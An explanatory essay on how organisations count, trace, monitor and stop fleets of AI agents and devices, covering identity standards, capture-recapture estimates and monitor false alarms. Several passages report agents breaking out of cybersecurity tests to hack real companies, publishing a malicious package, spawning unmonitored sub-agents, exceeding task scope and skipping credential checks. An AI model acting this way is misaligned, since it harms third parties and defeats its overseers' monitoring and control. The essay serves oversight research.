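# Can an owner know and govern what their autonomous machines and programs are doing?

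## What it means for an owner to know and govern a population of machines

One person or organisation can run thousands of autonomous devices and programs at once and lose track of them. Delivery robots, thermostats, scripts on forgotten servers and AI systems that answer a company's mail all act without anyone approving each action. To control such a collection, an owner has to be able to find out and change what it is doing. Engineers have long worked on parts of this problem in fleet management, network administration and computer security. AI safety researchers now work on it too, because programs built on language models carry out long jobs by themselves.

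The *owner* is the person or organisation on whose behalf a machine or program should act. Economists and lawyers call this role the "principal". The owner's *population* is every device, program and copy that the owner has set running, including those the owner has forgotten or never knew of. An *agent* is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. *Visibility into AI Agents* defines agents as systems that can pursue complex goals "with limited supervision". A *copy* is one running instance of a program or model, and the same program may be running in many places at once.

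Agents are already numerous. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing them, since the product launched in May. This count comes from the seller, excludes unregistered agents, and may include agents that are no longer running. Most U.S. businesses still do not use AI. Survey data in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share using any kind of AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026.

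### Whose machines they are

Fernhill, an invented grocery company, lists 10,000 machines and programs: 6,000 delivery robots, 1,000 office agents that order stock and answer complaints, and 3,000 refrigerators in customers' kitchens that reorder milk. One morning a manager asks what they are all doing. The robot dashboard shows 5,940 online. The other 60 may have flat batteries or may be working normally without a signal. Three more agents, which a contractor set up last year, still have a purchasing account but aren't on any list. Fernhill learned from a customer that the refrigerators got new software on Sunday.

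The refrigerators show why "the owner" can be hard to name. The *developer* makes a system, the *operator* runs it and the *user* gives it tasks. A manufacturer developed the refrigerator and only it can change the software, Fernhill operates the ordering service, and a family decides what to buy and can unplug the refrigerator. The manufacturer counts as the owner when deciding who should repair a security flaw, but the family does when deciding who pays for the milk.

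A developer and an operator also have different populations. Fernhill's office agents run on models from two AI companies, each of which has many other copies working for other customers. Neither company can see all of Fernhill's agents, and Fernhill can see only a small fraction of either company's copies.

In tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had developed the models and the institute operated the agents. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full abilities. A developer cannot assume that the safeguards it built into a model are on wherever the model runs.

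Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In one of their examples, a delivery company does not decide how its human drivers steer or carry parcels to the door, yet it can be fully in control of whether the parcels arrive on time. In another, a shepherd with a dog can move a herd without directing each sheep. They argue that nobody can have absolute control, partly because no system can have a response ready for everything that might happen around it. Fernhill's manager therefore doesn't need to know where each robot's wheels are pointing, but does need to know about the contractor's agents, because they spend Fernhill's money.

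### Six tasks

An owner's control can be divided into six tasks, and an owner can be good at one and hopeless at another.

| Task | What the owner does | What failure looks like at Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Keeps a true list of what is running, where, with what permissions and under whose responsibility | The contractor's three agents go on buying stock after the contractor has left |
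| Watching | Gathers evidence of what the machines do, through stored records, samples and alarms | A robot blocks the same wheelchair ramp for a month, and the company learns of it from a newspaper |
| Verifying | Checks which software a machine is running and how that software will behave | A robot reports version 9 while running version 7; or it really runs version 9, which has a fault that no test covered |
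| Instructing | Gets an order to the machines and confirms that they carry it out | A change of route reaches 5,940 robots, and sixty follow yesterday's map |
| Supervising | Has people judge what the machines are doing and step in | One employee faces 400 alerts an hour and approves them all |
| Stopping | Halts every copy and keeps it halted | Staff shut down an agent, and a scheduled job restarts it at midnight |

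Watching machines is easily confused with supervising them. Watching produces records, and a machine can do most of it, but supervising takes human attention, which does not grow with the number of machines. A company can therefore have complete records of everything its agents did without anyone having read them.

Much of the writing on AI agents is about the tasks that give an owner information. *Visibility into AI Agents* assesses three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Identifiers help an owner count agents, and the other two help the owner watch them. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see. This is a good reason to start with counting and watching, but they are not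 sufficient, since an owner may be able to watch a machine without being able to stop it.

### Not knowing, not being able to act, and not acting

People say that a company "lost control" of its machines in three different situations. The owner may not know what the machines are doing (*ignorance*), may know but be unable to act (*powerlessness*), or may be able to act but not do so (*inaction*).

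They correspond closely to a scheme in a paper by Chin and colleagues, who argue that anyone in control of anything needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and that control can fail at any of these points. Their footnotes give a disaster as an example of each failure. The example of ignorance is Air France Flight 447, whose crew had unreliable readings because ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. The example of powerlessness is Ayrton Senna, who could not steer at the 1994 San Marino Grand Prix because his steering column had fractured. The third example is the *Challenger* launch in 1986. Engineers had correctly identified the risk that a seal would fail in the cold, and NASA's managers had the information and the authority to wait, but they launched anyway under schedule pressure.

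The remedies hardly overlap. An owner who doesn't know what the machines are doing needs better lists and records. An owner who can't control them needs a way to send them orders and a tested way to stop them. Neither remedy helps an owner who has seen the alarm but would rather not interrupt the deliveries. That case requires a person with the duty and authority to act, or an outsider who can force the owner to act.

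In practice, one condition can also hide another. A company that has never used its stop command does not know whether it works, so the company may be powerless for years without finding out. A company can also know much less about some people or machines than others. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes using data from people who use its app, and so cuts routes that elderly passengers depend on. Fernhill makes a similar mistake if it judges the health of its fleet from the robots that report in, because robots in trouble are the most likely not to report.

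In the UK institute's tests, the problem was knowing what was happening, because staff had no purpose-built monitoring to follow the runs as they happened. The institute declared a security incident after general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

The political dispute is over whether owners are unable to control their machines or fail to act. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to treating the summer's best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents got into systems belonging to the company Hugging Face, as a sign of uncontrollable AI. They see a failure of corporate oversight and want ordinary corporate liability to deal with it. The UN panel they criticise partly agrees. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity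 practices were overlooked. But the panel is more worried that present training methods can produce agents that take up goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It leaves open whether today's safeguards will hold against agents able to understand them. The two sides mostly agree that the company was careless, and disagree more about whether the main problem is carelessness or the way developers train agents.

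### Loss of control

*Loss of control* means that the owner can no longer find out what the population of machines is doing, or can no longer change or stop it. An owner who has a working stop button but doesn't use it still has control, and is answerable for not using it. Chin and colleagues would define the term more broadly, since they count bad decisions as one of the ways control fails.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines loss of control much more narrowly. One or more general-purpose AI systems must "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". When a criminal hijacks 3,000 refrigerators, Fernhill and its customers lose control of them, but the case falls outside the definition because the criminal now controls them. The definition also excludes Fernhill's sixty silent robots if the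 company can send a van to collect them, since regaining control would then be neither extremely costly nor impossible. The Report expressly separates its scenarios from present-day cases of AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. The owner's ignorance is not enough by itself either. The Report covers it mainly where systems evade oversight, which excludes a company that has merely lost its list of machines.

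*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrow definition because it confines the term to catastrophic cases, which need a different kind of emergency response. It then bases its categories on whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible". Other bodies have since chosen looser definitions. The UN panel's definition is that people have lost control of an AI system that acts autonomously when they cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This omits the cost of recovery, but "reliably" is a strict requirement, so a stop command that works nine times in ten would not meet it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the idea that there is no clear path to regaining control, and adds that people might cause this deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

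Under a broad definition, nearly every organisation with computers has lost control of something. Chin and colleagues accept this, and write that such losses have long existed and do not require anything like superintelligence. The Report's wording is probably more useful to a government planning for catastrophe, but an owner who has to recall 6,000 robots by Friday needs the broad definition.

Inaction can also lead slowly to the other two conditions. The Report concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and distinguishes it from *passive* loss, which comes from over-reliance on AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the passive route, following the Report's previous edition. Competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI systems, the decisions grow more complex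 or opaque, and effective oversight becomes impractical or impossible without any machine resisting it. Fernhill could lose oversight this way by letting its agents handle all the purchasing until no employee remembers how the suppliers' contracts work.

### What changes with agents and copies

An owner who knows an ordinary machine's program knows, at least in principle, what the machine will do. But an agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, so the owner can't tell from the instructions what it did. In 122 runs with seven models, the UK institute found 19 actions that went outside the intended scope of the test. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, and 17 of the 19 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

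Researchers disagree about how much this reveals about the agents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and thinks that talk of machines going rogue hides the human decisions behind the event. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a research company, was more struck that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Some of the prompts were misconfigured, which gives Mitchell's view some support. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended, and a badly written prompt does not fully explain that. On either reading, the practical result for the owner is that the wording of the task did not set the limits of the agents' behaviour. In the OpenAI case too, no human directed the individual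 steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

Since the owner cannot list the steps in advance, more depends on what the agent can affect. The Report names three relevant features of an agent's surroundings: how critical the connected systems are, what access the agent has to the wider world, and which actions it may take. Tighter limits make the agent less useful. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between a subordinate's freedom to respond to the unexpected and its alignment with the goals of whoever is in charge. If Fernhill makes its purchasing agent ask before every order, the agent is safe but saves no time.

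Copies raise a separate difficulty because they can fail together. Suppose each of Fernhill's 1,000 office agents has a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, Fernhill should expect about ten a day, rarely more than twenty, and the chance that all 1,000 agents err on the same day is 1 in 10^2000. Now suppose the agents are copies with one shared flaw, which something triggers in all of them on 1% of days. The average is still ten errors a day, but all 1,000 now come on one day in 100. A manager who watches for a month will probably see no errors. Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes because they work with different instructions, permissions and histories. Their similarity also helps the owner, since a test of one copy is evidence about the others and a single repair can fix them all.

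Some programs can also start further copies, so the owner no longer decides how many are running. An office agent with permission to launch helpers for a big job can make Fernhill's list wrong within hours. Replication against the owner's wishes is harder. In February the Report concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, although in one laboratory study a model had copied code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers after researchers presented them to it as its own. That assessment predates the summer's incidents. By August the Singapore Consensus cited seven studies, from 2024 to 2026, on autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and related abilities.

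Machines are hardest to stop when they can copy themselves, as researchers at Xerox discovered decades ago with an experimental program that spread through their office network. An owner who halts 9,999 out of 10,000 ordinary machines has nearly finished. But if the remaining machine can copy itself, and the number of copies doubles every hour, the population is back to 10,000 in a little over 13 hours.

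## Counting the population and tracing each action to its owner

An owner of 10,000 machines cannot stop them all without knowing that each one exists, so the owner needs an *inventory*, a list of their machines and programs. When something goes wrong, the owner also needs *attribution*, which means tracing an action back to the copy that took it and to whoever is responsible for that copy.

### Building the inventory

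The most direct method is to register each agent when it is created. Fernhill could refuse to open a purchasing account for an agent until someone has entered its purpose, spending limit and a manager's name. Registration captures facts that no later search will recover, such as why anyone wanted the agent. But it misses agents that staff start without following the procedure, and entries go out of date. If Fernhill had registered the contractor's three agents, the entries might now name a person who has left.

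A network scan sends a message to every address on a network and records what answers. It can find a server that everyone has forgotten, if the server is on and the scan covers that part of the network. It won't find a robot with a flat battery, a refrigerator on a customer's home network or an agent that runs entirely in another company's cloud. Agents on employees' laptops are also hard to identify, because they often work through the employee's own account. In an August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, the U.S. standards agency NIST warned that such local agents make a central register hard to maintain.

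Bills and login records can reveal agents that nobody registered and no scan reached. An agent that uses a paid model adds to a bill, and an agent that opens the stock database leaves a login record. But the bill may show only one total for a whole department, and an employee may have used a free tool or a personal credit card. An abandoned device that incurs no charges and never logs in will not appear in the bills or the login records.

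All of these methods can miss agents that other agents start, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls "sub-agents". A sub-agent may use its parent's account, run on its parent's computer and add to its parent's bill. It may also finish between scans. If Fernhill scans once an hour, it has a one-in-twelve chance of catching a sub-agent that runs for five minutes. *Visibility into AI Agents* pointed out in 2024 that no method existed to determine when an agent had created another. An owner who controls the software that launches sub-agents can make it register each one, but this doesn't cover sub-agents that an agent starts through another company's service.

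### Estimating how many agents the searches missed

An owner can use two incomplete lists of agents to estimate roughly how many agents are on neither. Ecologists count fish with the same method, called *capture-recapture*. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose Fernhill suspects that the contractor's agents are not the only unregistered ones. One scan finds 400 unregistered agents, a second scan by a different method finds 300, and 150 appear in both. The second scan therefore found 150 of the 400 agents that the first had found, or 37.5%. If it also found 37.5% of all the agents there are, then 300 is 37.5% of the total, and the total is 800. In general, with *n*₁ agents in the first scan, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimate is

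*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 300 / 150 = 800.

| | In the second scan | Not in the second scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first scan | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Not in the first scan | 150 | 250 (estimated) | 400 |
| Total | 300 | 500 | 800 |

Together, the scans found 550 different agents (400 + 300 − 150), which leaves an estimated 250 that neither scan found. Chance makes that estimate uncertain by about 70 agents either way, at the 95% confidence level.

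The much larger danger is that both scans miss the same agents. The calculation assumes that the scans are independent, so that an agent missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Suppose another 600 agents run on employees' laptops, where neither scan can detect them. The scans still find 400 and 300 agents, with 150 in both, and the estimate is still 800, but the true total is 1,400. Fernhill would believe it had missed 250 agents when it had missed 850, and it could not discover the error from the scan results.

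A milder form of this problem is probably common. Agents that run all day are easier for both scans to find than agents that run for a few minutes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Other errors can make the estimate too high, so it isn't a reliable minimum. If 50 of the 150 shared agents have different names on the two lists, Fernhill will count only 100 matches and estimate a total of 1,200. Agents that finish between the two scans also raise the estimate.

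Fernhill can improve its estimate by choosing methods with different weaknesses, such as a network scan and a search of the bills. It can also test them. A manager could start forty harmless agents in the company's cloud account and forty on laptops, without telling the people who run the scans. If the scans find thirty in the cloud and none on the laptops, the company knows where its estimate fails.

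### One password, 500 copies

An owner can find a copy and still be unable to trace what it did. A typical log entry gives the time, the account and the action. Suppose 500 copies of Fernhill's purchasing agent share one password, and at 3:12 one of them orders 9,000 crates of lettuce. The log shows that the purchasing account placed the order, but not which copy did. An investigator might narrow the search by comparing the order with each copy's transcript, if Fernhill kept the transcripts and the clocks agree.

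The culprit may not even be one of the 500. Programs often log in with an *API key*, a long password for software. NIST points out that a fixed key does not prove identity, because any person or program that has it can use it. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, NIST adds. A shared key also makes intervention more disruptive, because Fernhill can't cancel it without cutting off the 499 copies that did nothing wrong.

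The same confusion arises when an employee lets an agent use her account. The log then shows that she ordered the lettuce. She can blame the agent, truthfully or not, and the company has no good way to check.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures suggesting that agents normally lack identities of their own: only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having them, 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, and the rest let them use credentials made for humans. The paper also cites an analysis of 27 million "non-human identities" in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. That ratio covers the accounts and keys of all kinds of software, so it is a poor guide to the number of AI agents, but it does show how many credentials a company may have to sort through.

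The remedy is to give each copy its own short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people confuse when they ask which agent did something. At Fernhill, the *model* is what an AI company trained. The *agent* is that model with Fernhill's instructions and tools. The *workload* is the particular process running on a server, and the *delegated authority* is the manager's permission to spend money. All 500 purchasing agents may have the same model and instructions, so only the workload identity distinguishes them. SPIFFE, an open standard, already lets a company issue a short-lived certificate to each running process after checking what the process is. The certificate shows which process acted, but it can't guarantee what that process will do next.

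Delegation is harder. Suppose a manager authorises a purchasing agent, which passes part of the job to a helper, and the helper places an order with a supplier's agent. Each step should narrow the permissions, so the helper cannot spend more than the manager allowed. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password, handles one such step well. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no standard in use lets the supplier verify the whole chain.

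### An identifier for outsiders

Separate credentials help Fernhill trace its own agents, but an outsider who gets a thousand junk orders from one of them may not know whom to contact. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that an agent would present to whoever it deals with. The paper compares these identifiers to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that particular plane's maintenance and accident history.

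Their identifier belongs to an *instance*, which is roughly one user's continuous session with a system. One part of the identifier is the same for every instance of the system, and another is unique to the instance. The identifier comes with *attributes*, meaning any information that could help someone decide whether to deal with the instance or investigate it afterwards. They tentatively suggest starting with documentation of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. *Visibility into AI Agents* earlier described a fuller "agent card", which could also include the user's goals, the tools the agent can use and the people responsible for it.

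The *deployer*, the company that runs the AI system for users, would issue the identifiers. It can see when new sessions begin and attach an identifier to the requests they send. A trustworthy identifier must be protected against being altered in transit, forged in the deployer's name, or attached to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing encryption and digital signatures could provide this protection. But an identifier with a valid signature can still contain false information, and the deployer may have forgotten to update it. Checking what software is actually running also requires attestation, in which a device's hardware signs a report of what is loaded on it.

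Chan and colleagues imagine a case in which links between agents could help trace a telephone scam to the user behind it. The user tells an agent to run the scam, and it starts several more agents at different AI companies to make the calls. The phone company records each caller's identifier, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might reach the same person through internet addresses, only more slowly. A scammer could also pick an AI company that issues no identifiers, or run the agents without any deployer. The phone company would then have to recognise which callers are agents and refuse calls from those without identifiers.

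Honest users can break the links too. A user who copies an old conversation into a new session in effect continues the old agent, but the continuation has no recorded parent. Another user may combine the answers of two deployers' agents into a third system that neither deployer can detect.

The main objection is about privacy. Even if an agent's identifier is random, the times and details of its activities may be enough to identify its user. The deployer may also keep a table matching identifiers to accounts, which a thief could steal or a government could demand. Businesses could use the identifier like a browser cookie, to recognise an agent across visits and build a profile of its user's preferences. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents is close to being information about the people.

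This objection is hard to get around, because the record that lets an investigator find a scammer would let someone else find a dissident. A family may also not want its refrigerator to use the same permanent identifier at every shop. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different attributes to different parties, perhaps revealing the user's identity only to authorities. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and want agents without identifiers to still have access to services. The objection is much weaker inside a company. Fernhill, for example, has every right to know which of its purchasing agents bought the lettuce.

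### Standards and indexes in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since developed several protocols for payments, one of the uses that Chan and colleagues singled out. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three. In Google's, the user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of the transaction. Visa's lets a merchant authenticate an agent, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout.

No common system has emerged, however. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that the platforms companies use to run agents increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format. This makes it harder to match one list against another, and a failure to match lists is how 800 agents came to be counted as 1,200 above. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found that none covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement.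 They rated only one, the family of standards that includes SPIFFE, as ready for use, and it does not deal with what an agent may do. It also isn't settled who should keep a shared register. *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) proposes a hierarchy of registries with different tiers of trust. It is an Internet-Draft, a type of document that anyone may submit for discussion.

In February 2026 NIST asked for advice on basic questions about agent identity: what information it must include, whether it should be permanent or last for only one task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The first phase of the project covers agents inside organisations and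 excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, since a company can enforce rules on its own agents, but it postpones the problem that most concerned Chan and colleagues.

Even when a standard exists, people may not use it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, which makes proof of identity optional. *AIP* (2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers using the protocol, none of which required proof of identity. It adds that in Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for agents to work together, agents write their own identity cards, which are unverified. Agents also don't reliably check each other. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which agents built on language models were supposed to verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed to skip the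 whole procedure. It would be safer to have ordinary software refuse unidentified requests.

Researchers have also begun to catalogue agents from outside. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of agent products in use. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven publish stable labels and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests so that websites can verify where they came from.

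Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and developers' corrections and did not test the products, so some agents may identify themselves in undocumented ways. Their index also lists products, each of which may have any number of copies. A website that verifies ChatGPT Agent's signature can tell that the visitor is ChatGPT Agent, but the signature alone doesn't show who the agent is acting for.

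### What organisations report about their own agents

The best-known figures on tracing come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported in its article *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (24 February 2026). Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey. The article does not give the dates of the fieldwork. It also omits the number of respondents, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error from it.

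In the survey, 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system across all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not do it at all and 16% were unsure. An inventory that updated in real time was in place for 21% of respondents, and 32% had one that did not. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% didn't know.

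Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% of respondents say they can trace every agent's actions but have no up-to-date list of agents. This is possible, since good logs can identify an agent missing from the list, but it suggests some optimism. Also, 45% said they had "end-to-end session tracing", far more than the 28% who said they could trace actions everywhere. Presumably many companies have installed the tool on only some of their systems.

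Security staff can reliably report whether their company has a register, since they are likely to be the people who use it, but not whether it is complete, because they can't account for agents they have never heard of. OpenAI, which presumably has better tools than most, needed days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face case. Staff may also exaggerate the gaps when they want a bigger budget, and a company that sells identity software benefits from alarming results. I expect unknown agents to bias the answers more than exaggeration does, but the survey can't settle this. The percentages also don't show what share of agents is traceable, because a company with ten agents counts as much as one with 10,000.

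A company could measure this directly. Fernhill could pick 100 payments at random from the purchasing account's bank statements and ask its staff to name the copy that made each one and the manager responsible for it. If they can do so for 70, the share they could trace among all payments from the account is probably between 60% and 78%. The sample has to come from the bank statements because Fernhill's own agent logs would leave out payments by any agent the company has failed to log.

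## Watching: logs, samples and alarms

An owner with a perfect inventory knows which machines exist, but not what they have done. To find out, the owner needs software to record their actions and must keep the records. A person or program must then read the records and get a warning to someone who can act. If any of these steps fails, the owner won't find out.

The Fernhill robot blocked a wheelchair ramp for a month, and the manager heard about it from a newspaper. Several faults could explain this, and each needs a different repair. The robot may have logged its position only while it was moving. It may have logged everything but overwritten the file each night, or sent the file to head office, where nobody opened it. Or a program may have read the file, detected the problem and emailed a warning to a contractor who had left the year before.

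Anthropic has at times failed to record what its agents were doing. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), old instructions led one agent to start sub-agents that ran outside the company's monitoring. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered the sub-agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to confirm this.

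The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests. It affected about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 outside contractors, up to April 2026. The raw transcripts survived, but nothing marked the ones that needed review. An owner who turns off a safeguard on purpose has more reason to keep logging, so separate settings should control the two.

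Monitoring sometimes works all the way from detection to shutdown. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff then took another two and a half hours to stop the run, about eight times as long as it had taken to detect the behaviour and begin the review.

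### Anthropic's review of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to check whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began searching old transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July they had identified three incidents. On 27 July they notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and the three affected organisations. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

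The search covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six, a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed.

All six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew it.

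- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

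The evidence was clear. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. The public library's security system also removed the malicious package automatically, but no warning reached Anthropic.

Anthropic had missed the runs because it hardly looked at tests of this kind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had put more effort into watching the coding agents its own staff use. It had also relied on the set-up of the test environment as its main protection, and staff who believe a test has no internet connection have little reason to search its logs for visits to websites.

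Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, welcomed the review but was troubled by the apparent lack of real-time monitoring. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, so a person who checked every few hours could have interrupted it.

On 9 September, Anthropic corrected the July account. In its first search, the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The missing set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's systems. This happened in January, but the July account had dated the earliest incidents to April. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, and Anthropic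 had been unaware of that incident for more than six months.

In the January run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task. The command to abandon it failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried seven more times before the run ended. A rule to alert someone whenever an agent repeatedly tried to quit would have been easy to write.

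Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* comments that almost no other developer could have afforded this. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, whereas a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none left from January.

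### Why a sample misses rare events

Sampling was a poor way to find these runs. Take the July figures of six bad runs among 141,006, and suppose that a reader recognises every bad run they see. A random sample of 1,000 leaves out any particular run with probability 1 − 1,000/141,006, or about 0.9929. The chance that it contains at least one of the six is

1 − 0.9929⁶ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. For a 95% chance, someone would have to read about 55,000 runs, which is 39% of the total.

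Even a sample of those 55,000 runs would probably miss at least one of the three incidents. Two of them happened in a single run each, so the chance of including all three is only 13%. Raising that chance to 95% would require sampling about 137,000 runs, which is nearly all of them.

An owner can also read too much into a clean sample. If a random sample of 1,000 runs contains no bad ones, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all runs are bad. Out of 141,006 runs, about 420 could still be bad. Sampling works much better for common faults. If 1% of Fernhill's deliveries went to the wrong door, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some.

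All this assumes that the owner samples from a complete list. The January run was not among the 141,006, so no sample of them could have included it.

### False alarms

The alternative is a *monitor*, a program or model that reads every log and flags the suspicious ones for a person. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs and catches 90% of bad ones. On Anthropic's July figures, it would raise about 141 false alarms (0.1% of 141,000) and five or six true ones (90% of six), so about one alarm in 27 would be real.

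| Method | Runs a person reads | Chance of finding at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,000 | 1,000 | 4% | about 1 in 700,000 |
| Random sample of 55,000 | 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| Monitor on every run | about 146 | over 99.9% | 81% |

The monitor is far better on these assumptions, but that depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. If the rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, there would be 1,410 false alarms for the same five or six true ones. The first pass of Anthropic's larger search flagged 1.9% of transcripts, or 9.2 million. Reviewing each of these for ten minutes would have occupied more than 750 people for a year, which is why Anthropic gave the job to Claude.

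A monitor can also catch every incident and still be useless if it flags most harmless runs too. Anthropic tested the filters that stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks and found that they would have blocked all three of the July incidents. But the filters were triggered by the opening instructions, which describe an attack, so they would presumably have blocked most of the other 141,000 runs as well. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests.

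People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. OpenAI also did not act on early signals before the Hugging Face intrusion. One person can properly judge only so many alarms, so an owner who makes a monitor more sensitive may end up knowing less.

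### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned within days what its agents were doing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute was using seven models to compare a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with an existing one.

By the report's figures, Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project.

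The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. They then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading.

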